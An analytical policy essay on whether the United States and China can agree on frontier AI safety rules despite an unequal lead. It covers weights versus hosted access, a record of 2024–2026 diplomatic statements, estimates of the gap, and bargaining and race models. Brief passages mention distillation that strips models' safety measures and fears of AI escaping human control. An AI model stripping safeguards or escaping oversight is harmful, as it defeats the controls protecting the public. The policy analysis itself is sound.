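# Cooperation on frontier AI safety between rival states of unequal capability

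## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and how far apart they are

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. American companies lead in building these models, and Chinese companies come second. The two governments treat the technology as a contest, but both fear that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models to attack banks and computer networks, and that the systems will escape human control. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from nonstate actors, meaning people and groups who do not act for a government. He also said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead.

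Rival states have made security agreements before while one of them was stronger. An agreement on missiles covers objects that inspectors can count, while one on AI models covers files that anyone holding them can copy and services that people use remotely. Can a bargain that rests on one side's lead support rules on AI models that let each side check the other? That depends first on what there is to guard, what the two governments have promised so far, and how long the lead is.

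### Weights and access

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Producing the weights takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are files that ordinary storage can hold. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) can run the model without the help or knowledge of the company that trained it.

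Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The press often calls these open-weight models "open source". In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that users can modify such a model out of the developer's sight, so the developer can hardly maintain the safety controls it built in. No one can recall the model after release. Almost all of China's models are open-weight. The United States does not restrict open-weight models either, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them.

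With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines and users send requests over a network. The provider can decide who may have an account, block some kinds of request, keep records and cut a customer off. Refusals, filters and monitoring of this sort are called guardrails.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe how the American company Anthropic used nearly all of these powers in 2026. On 7 April it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so that they could strengthen their systems against the kind of attacks Mythos made possible. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5,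 a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access, and the company withdrew the model from public use. By July the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still confined the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in April, neither the company nor the government could have imposed these restrictions afterwards.

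Stealing a model also differs from stealing a weapon, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Counting the owner's files won't reveal the theft, whereas counting a stock of missiles would show that one was missing. Seizing a stolen copy also achieves little, because the thief can easily make more. A nuclear inspector can weigh the material in a store and compare the result with the books, but this method has no counterpart for model weights, which can be in two places at once.

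The danger is limited because a thief needs enough compute to run a stolen model, and the model stays as it was when it was stolen while newer models improve. But a model that can find security holes in a hospital's software today will still be able to find them in two years, unless someone has fixed them.

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them. Hosting therefore protects a model's weights much better than its abilities, since any answer given to a customer can be used as training data. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House's science and technology office alleged in an April 2026 memo that Chinese actors were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale and stripping away the safety measures in the process. The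 office did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns.

### The diplomatic record

By late November 2026, the United States and China had made a series of statements on AI that differed greatly in status. None of the wording on AI quoted below gives either side a way to check on the other.

| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First intergovernmental talks on AI risk | A meeting that stalled |
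| November 2024, Peru | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Matching public statements by both presidents |
| 14 May 2026, Beijing | Protocol on nonstate actors | Bessent's remark in a television interview |
| 19 May 2026 | Intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Remark by a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman |
| 26 September 2026, after the Washington summit | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
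| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's prepared speech |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Coordination on AI risks, human control of AI | Xi's words in the Chinese account of the meeting |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Remarks by Trump and Bessent |

The Geneva talks grew out of a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had appeared to want an emergency channel for AI. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security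 adviser at the time, gave the newspaper a different explanation, saying that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Better-matched delegations would help if the choice of delegates was the problem, but they would do little to ease a suspicion that the United States proposes limits in order to stay ahead.

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi each declared that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Command and control also includes early warning, communications and planning, and a government could use AI in all three while a person still decided whether to fire. MacCarthy and Schonander say this was not a formal agreement. Neither government made its own restraint conditional on the other's,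 and what the diplomats negotiated was the timing and setting of the announcement. Since neither side gave anything up to obtain the other's statement, neither had much need to verify it.

By Sullivan's account, the incoming Trump administration did not seem particularly interested in continuing until Mythos appeared. Officials then moved quickly, holding quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. According to Semafor, Bessent told the television network CNBC on 14 May that the talks would concern best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". In the Reuters report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) paraphrased the aim as keeping bad actors from "exploiting" the models.

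The two verbs imply different rules. Getting hold of a model strictly means obtaining its weights, so a protocol against that would cover data centre security and perhaps open release. Someone can exploit a hosted model with only an account, so a protocol against exploitation would have to cover how customers are vetted and monitored. Bessent did not say which he meant, or whether he meant both.

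On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, but he did not confirm a protocol. A dialogue commits the parties only to meet. Both governments worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), so China probably shared the American aim at least partly. The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), led with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that both governments still use.

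No text of the May protocol appears to have been published, and there is good reason to doubt that one existed by the summer, because two months after Bessent's remark specialists still disagreed about what the talks should produce. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the governments could define "red lines" on matters such as cyber operations, model theft and use by nonstate actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who collect these views, argued instead for a regular exchange between technical experts without bargaining, with open-weight policy, export controls and Chinese access to American models all excluded from discussion.

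In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under Trump would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Bessent pressed for an incident channel in a meeting with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The White House then issued a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for discussing the dangers and advantages of the technology, and the next exchange was due by November 2026. They also agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI.

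China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in its own one-page statement. The statement gave little detail, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel and the dialogue are the firmest commitments in the record because both governments put them in writing, but the two sides agreed only to exchange views and set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

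On the day the statements came out, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said that a country in the lead does not open its technology to the other side, so in his view the Dialogue was not for sharing capability.

Bessent described the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He had also used the phrase "best practices" in May, and six months later he still spoke of the exchange as something in the future.

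Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026) for Guangming Online. In it, Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Both remarks are appeals. The only agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for the "relationship of strategic stability" as a whole, and it does not mention the SI Dialogue or the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* therefore somewhat overstates the Chinese account when it reports that both sides pledged greater cooperation on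 AI. It remains unclear whether the Dialogue met separately in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi did issue a joint declaration that day with President Putin of Russia, in which the three agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The rivalry over chips continued. The analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that an American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

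After returning to Washington, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report published by KJZZ. The remark was a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China catch up, but it does not yet commit either government to anything specific.

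On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version is much broader, because it would also cover the many military decisions short of launching a major operation, including those about individual targets. VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have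 yet to decide which operations count as major.

A fourth meeting of the year is due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The subject of the talks has shifted over these six months. Bessent began with nonstate actors. The September wording covers risks in general and incidents, and the November wording covers testing and human control. Nonstate actors do not appear in any of the later wording quoted here, though an exchange on testing could well touch on them. The original aim would call for rules on weights and access, but its only source is still a remark in an interview.

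### The size of the lead

Trump has given the longest estimate of the American lead. In September he said, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and added that some people say two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave the lead as his reason for refusing to share technology, but did not explain how he had arrived at the figure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that China lags by about 7 months on average, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

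The usual way to measure a lead in months is to take the best score from the trailing country's models and find when a model from the leading country first reached it. If a Chinese model released in August matches the score an American model reached in January, the lag is seven months. This method converts scores on different tests into a unit anyone can understand, but the result depends on several choices.

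One of them is the period an estimate covers. An average shows how far behind Chinese models have tended to be, but the gap in any given month may be longer or shorter because it grows with each American release and shrinks with each Chinese one. A politician who speaks just after a strong American release can accurately give a much larger figure than the average.

A country can also be close behind in one skill and far behind in another, so its lag on cyber tasks may differ from its lag in general ability. The cyber figure is arguably more useful for a protocol on nonstate actors, because both governments' alarm in the spring was over attacks on software. It is also a better guide to how soon a criminal gang could have a tool for breaking into banks.

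Estimates of the American lead also depend on which models are compared. When only a select group of organisations could use Mythos, a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out and made the lead look shorter than it was. If Chinese developers hold back their best work, such a comparison could also make the lead look longer than it is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that some in the American AI community wonder whether China has an advanced programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere", though most insiders believe that Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its true intentions.

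The lag of open-weight models behind the best hosted ones can understate China's lag behind the United States. The two are easy to confuse because nearly all Chinese models are open, but American developers publish open models too. When the best open model is American, the open-weight lag is shorter than the Chinese one.

Distillation further complicates the comparison. A developer who trains on a stronger model's answers may match that model on many tests without being able to produce the next advance alone. The measured gap would then understate how far behind the developer is in independent ability, and it could widen again if the leading companies found a way to stop the copying.

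Other comparisons show a larger American lead. Bessent said in November that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Sheehan noted that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion in May, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market. Chips and money are needed to build future models, which may explain why an official thinking about chips puts the gap in years while an institute that tests finished models puts it in months.

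Some observers doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the United States concentrates on artificial general intelligence, roughly a model able to do any intellectual task that a person can, while China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of its economy. On that view, China lags at the frontier partly by choice. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, disagrees that China's position is strategic. He points to Chinese laboratory leaders who have complained openly about their shortage of compute, some of whom have said that they may never catch up. Remler's evidence seems stronger because it comes from the people doing the work, who are admitting a weakness. It is still compatible with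 much of what Kennedy says, since a country short of compute has good reason to use what it has for applications.

Official statements about the gap deserve more caution than test results, because governments also use them to negotiate. An American president benefits from claiming a long lead, both in domestic politics and in negotiations with China. The Los Angeles Times notes that Beijing has often sought concessions by saying it was behind, as it did when negotiating to join the World Trade Organization.

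For keeping dangerous models from nonstate actors, the American lead matters mainly as a delay. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. If Chinese developers trail by 4 months on the relevant tasks, they would have reached its level in early August, or in early November if they trail by 7 months. Trump's figure of a year to a year and a half puts the date between April and October 2027. These dates are calculated from the announcement, and the true ones would be somewhat earlier if Mythos was ready before then. But Chinese developers usually publish their weights. Unless that changes, anyone with enough compute can get a model of a given level roughly when a Chinese developer reaches it, however well American companies guard their own models.

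## Why a leader and a follower would agree, and whether the agreement would last

Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the United States and China could hold AI talks "because we are in the lead", and that he did not think "the same discussions" would take place if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). His claim rests on a general idea about how states behave when one is ahead of the other, which can be read in two ways.

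On one reading, the American lead makes China willing to talk. A country that is behind may fear what the other's models could do to its banks and networks, or it may hope to learn something. Lawder reported the interview this way, writing that Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. On the other reading, the lead makes the United States willing, because a government that feels safely ahead can discuss its models without much fear that doing so will hurt it. If China's willingness depends on the lead, Washington can improve the prospects for agreement by lengthening it. But if the lead matters because it makes the United States willing, lengthening it will not make China more agreeable, and a shorter lead may cause the United States to walk away.

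The record fits neither reading well. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted to discuss export controls, and in 2025, when the Trump administration showed little interest in talks. Its lead therefore cannot explain why the talks revived in spring 2026, but the alarm over Mythos can. A government that is ahead may be comfortable with talks and still dislike binding limits, and the lead has made Trump less willing to accept them. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

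Bessent's remark about China being ahead is odd whether countries negotiate because they are behind or because they feel secure in the lead. With China ahead, the United States would have come to the table for the first reason, or China for the second. Perhaps he was thinking of the content of the talks. In the same interview he said that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" on the models and roll them out to the world, and a leading China would presumably have started from Chinese practices. It is plausible that the leader writes the rules, but that gives the follower a reason to distrust them.

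### Whether a longer lead would help

McGuire makes the fullest case for negotiating from a lead in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit. He puts the American lead at eight months, and argues that while China believes it can close a gap of that size, it will not accept limits on its progress and will instead use talks to get access to American technology. In his view, tighter export controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American models as a profound threat and would accept an agreement that put even modest limits on them. It would also keep the agreement, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating and punish it. McGuire rejects letting China catch up and hoping that it keeps its word. He also rejects waiting for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis.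 VOA reported that after the September summit he still thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up, though he saw some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

McGuire's plan does not solve the problem of verification. He says that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify, and a longer lead would improve detection only for the United States. China would still have no way to check the "modest constraints" on American models, which would be its reason for signing.

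It is also unclear why a country two years ahead would accept any constraints. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls that could enforce agreements, suggests that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join a treaty, given plausible values for the prize and the risk of catastrophe. If it thought the prize large enough and the risk low enough, it would stay out unless the follower offered concessions. China would then have to make concessions to get the United States to accept safety rules, an arrangement that few people in Washington or Beijing seem to have in mind.

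McGuire's plan would also confirm a suspicion that Sullivan described among officials in Beijing, who see American proposals for limits as a trap. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. Officials who believe this are unlikely to change their minds when Washington pairs an offer of safety talks with a campaign to hold China back. The campaign might not work either. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, the journalist discusses his argument that the chip controls have already failed.

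Other specialists expect better talks as the gap narrows. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China has gained confidence from now having several capable models, and that its leaders speak about safety a little more openly. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued before the May summit that Chinese models would soon have capabilities like those of Mythos and pose comparable risks. He wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that this makes a serious conversation about extreme risks possible for the first time. Their evidence supports a version of the view that stable agreements require near-parity, though neither man makes that claim. In this version, a follower bargains more seriously once it has dangerous models of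 its own and no longer has to sign from a weak position.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts an older, opposing theory by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a preponderance of power prevents conflict because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. This theory explains why wars do not start, but a state that can get what it wants without fighting may also be able to get it without an agreement.

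American sceptics think talks would hurt the leader. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property. His fellow Democrat Andy Kim was open to a dialogue, and the Republican James Lankford supported one, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, objects to limits on development. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Center adds that Beijing might let the Americans agonise over safety while it pushes its own models around the world. Blumenthal's worry applies to any exchange of technical knowledge, while Sacks's applies only to an agreement that slows the United States. A protocol on nonstate actors might not slow it, because a company can restrict who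 uses one model while developing the next.

### An illustration of the bargain

A simple example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what a protocol would need. Suppose that misuse of powerful models costs each country 10 if neither country restricts its models, 6 if only the leader does, and 1 if both do. Restricting costs the leader 1, because its companies mostly host their models already. It costs the follower 6, because its companies would have to stop publishing weights. Adding the cost of misuse to the cost of restricting gives these totals:

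| | Leader's total cost | Follower's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restricts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader restricts | 7 | 6 |
| Both restrict | 2 | 7 |
| Both restrict and the leader transfers 3 | 5 | 4 |

The leader restricts even if the follower does nothing, because it then bears 7 instead of 10. The follower can rely on this. Once the leader has restricted, the follower bears 6 if it does nothing and 7 if it joins, so it refuses. But the two countries together would bear 9 if both restricted, compared with 13 when the leader acts alone, so the leader can compensate the follower for joining and still benefit. The follower will accept any transfer worth more than 1, and the leader gains as long as it gives up less than 5.

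A single payment in advance would not work, because the follower could take the transfer, then drop its restrictions and save 1. The leader would have to pay in instalments and stop paying if the follower dropped its restrictions, so it would need some way to detect that.

Now suppose that the leader offers advanced chips or access to its best models, and that this reduces its lead by 6. Its total loss becomes 8, which is worse than the 7 it bears by restricting alone, so it refuses the deal however much the follower values the offer. Chips and model access are attractive to the follower because they help it catch up, which is also why the leader is reluctant to provide them. Tariff cuts, or early warning of flaws in software that both countries use, would reduce the leader's lead much less.

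The form of the benefits a leader gives a follower also affects whether the leader can withdraw them. It can cut off access to a hosted model or rented computing power within hours, but it cannot recall chips it has already delivered.

### Chips as an inducement

At the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to Lawder. Nothing on the public record connects the sales to a Chinese commitment on AI safety. Bessent said he had no knowledge of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the discussion when he proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials in September.

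The H200 would also have been a weak inducement. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese customers had ordered few while the country built up its own chip industry. The United States tightened its controls that month, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. An offer that the follower hardly takes up is probably worth very little to it, perhaps less than the 1 it would need in the example.

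China may still be short of chips despite its few orders, since some of its laboratory leaders complain of a shortage. Beijing may prefer to keep customers for its own chip makers, even if this hurts its AI companies. A commentary from Fudan University on the May summit describes the dispute over advanced chips as a "long game". A more powerful chip would appeal more to China, but selling it would also reduce the United States' lead further.

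Singer wants the United States to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise oppose giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open models. They favour "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan, in which each country adopts a measure because it wants to. This could work well for testing methods, which a country has its own reasons to improve. It would not lead the follower in the example to restrict its models, because the follower loses more than it gains by restricting them. If Chinese companies see open release as central to their business, parallel action probably won't close the largest gap in a protocol on nonstate actors.

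### Relative gains

Even an affordable transfer can fail if each government cares how much the other gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in the 1980s that a state may refuse a beneficial agreement because its partner would gain more and might later use the difference against it. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind.

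In the example, a transfer of 4 leaves the leader better off by 1 and the follower by 3. A leader that cares only about its own position (k = 0) accepts. A leader with k = 1 refuses, because its satisfaction is 1 − (3 − 1) = −1. If both countries have k = 1, they can agree only on transfers between about 2.3 and 3.7, instead of between 1 and 5. Both would still accept a transfer of 3, because each gains 2, and an even split is acceptable to both however large k is. Concern about relative gains therefore makes agreement harder but still possible, provided the two sides can divide the benefits finely enough, which is easier with tariffs than with permission to buy a particular chip.

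Duncan Snidal objected that concern about relative gains is strongest when only two states matter and weakens as others join, because a state that bargains too long with one partner may then fall behind everyone else. His objection has less force in frontier AI, where two countries are so far ahead. Robert Powell argued that states do not inherently value relative gains and worry about them only when a rival could turn its gain into a usable threat. On Powell's reasoning, a protocol on nonstate actors should raise little concern where it only protects both countries from criminals, since that protection gives neither a weapon against the other. The United States has little reason to mind if China becomes safer from bank fraud, but good reason to mind if achieving that requires giving China computing power that could train models for its military. The dispute over relative gains is therefore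 likely to centre on what is given in exchange for cooperation, and a protocol that required no such exchange would largely avoid it.

### Promises when the lead may change

A bargain that suits both sides today may not suit them next year. James Fearon showed in the 1990s that two states can fail to settle a dispute even when both know fighting would be wasteful. If one of them is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. The declining state may then prefer to fight before it weakens further. International relations scholars call this the commitment problem, and Powell later argued that it is worst when shifts in power are large and fast.

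Because the American lead is measured in months, both sides have reason to worry. The United States may fear that China will accept rules while it is behind and abandon them once it catches up. If so, the United States will prefer export controls, which slow China's catching up, to promises about what will happen afterward. China may fear that the American lead will grow, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research, and that the United States will then see no need to keep a bargain with a weaker state. Each fear is a reason to make the agreement short-term and to avoid any concession that cannot be reversed.

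*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this problem in which the lead does not visibly change. It considers an agreement to pause frontier development, which goes much further than a protocol on nonstate actors, and its numbers are illustrative. The follower starts six months behind. Each month, its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap, and diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader, closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, a gap of size G closes in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. In the full model, which also allows research to speed up, the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

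If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower goes on installing chips, so a secret programme would move faster the later it began. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have to notice and respond within that time.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. Each gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time, and 1 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of getting 1 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2 average out to 2.5, the same as cooperating. As the time for a response shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection. After nearly 19 months, monitoring costs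 more than they gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting.

Near-parity makes an agreement harder to start in this model. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's starting cost of monitoring, that is too little time for an agreement to begin. This is evidence against the idea that agreements become more stable as rivals draw level, at least where cheating brings a decisive advantage. Gan's result depends heavily on that condition. He treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in his calibration the leader still reaches the final stage of development first after it restarts.

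In the model, halving the spread of know-how from leader to follower adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. The United States would slow the spread of know-how through better security at its laboratories, and the growth of research capacity through chip controls. The comparison does not show which policy gains more time for the same effort, since a government may find one much harder to halve than the other. But it suggests that a plan to lengthen the lead, such as McGuire's, should put as much emphasis on preventing copying as on controlling chips.

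### What race models imply about the size of a lead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out one of the first formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between them.

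If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, so trying to win is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The follower holds back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as trying to win, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises the limit to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect, so in this model diplomacy can reduce the risk as much as a longer lead can.

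A longer lead lets the leader be careful, but it is less certain to make the follower careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are close together and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. When one is well ahead, sometimes the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake, which the paper calls "Subversion". In the payoff example above, the leader likewise restricts and the follower does not. In the paper's model, both states reliably pause only when both believe that a loss of control would be very harmful, and a larger gap cannot produce that belief in the follower.

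*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the concern about followers. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's previous actions. The finding gives some reason to doubt that pushing China further back would make its developers more cautious, although players in a laboratory game are not governments.

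The race models assume a large prize for finishing first, which limits how well they apply to the May protocol. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe also included first-mover advantages in their model, which combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). There is no comparable prize for cheating on a commitment to keep AI models from criminals, since a country that secretly let gangs use its models would gain little unless the gangs worked for it. The race models apply to the protocol mainly where a restriction would slow a country down, for instance by stopping its companies from publishing AI models that win them users abroad.

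### Whether the follower's restraint comes too late

A further concern is that an agreement based on the United States' lead would weaken just when people needed it most. While Chinese models are well behind, criminals can do less damage with them, so it matters little whether Chinese companies restrict them. As China catches up, its restraint becomes much more important, but the United States has less of a lead to bargain with.

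The argument is right about American bargaining power but leaves out China's own interest. In the payoff example, the follower refuses because it loses only 6 from misuse when the leader restricts alone. Suppose the follower's models become almost as dangerous as the leader's, so that each country's loss from misuse is 9.5 when only one of them restricts. The follower then loses 9.5 if it refuses and 7 if it joins, so it joins without any payment, even though the leader has less bargaining power than before.

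Parity replaces this problem with a different one. If the follower does not restrict, the leader now bears 10.5 by restricting alone and 10 by doing nothing, so it no longer restricts by itself. Each country wants to restrict if the other does, but neither wants to go first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as this kind of "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and argue that mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. Being able to check on the other side solves a trust dilemma, whereas payments do not. As the gap closes, verification should therefore matter more to the United States, and chips should matter less.

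This better outcome depends on the follower's costs. If open models became more profitable, so that giving up publishing them cost China 9 instead of 6, joining would cost it 10 in total and it would still refuse. The evidence is mixed. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. But China's open-model business is growing, so restrictions would cost it more.

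Since no one can recall published weights, a rule about a dangerous ability has to be in force before any open model has that ability. The best time to agree would be while China is still some way short of that level and would give up little by making the promise, although the United States would then have to trust China to keep its promise later, when doing so would mean giving up much more. On the shorter estimates of the lag, that time may already have passed for models as capable as the first version of Mythos. Negotiators could still set rules for abilities that no model yet has.

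### Leaving the agreement

The balance between the two countries may change, so each will want to know how it could leave an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how earlier treaties handled withdrawal. None of them set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms are mostly for a state that wants to leave early, and often let it do so by citing "extraordinary events" that threaten its "supreme interests". The notice they require varies widely.

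| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
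| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | None |

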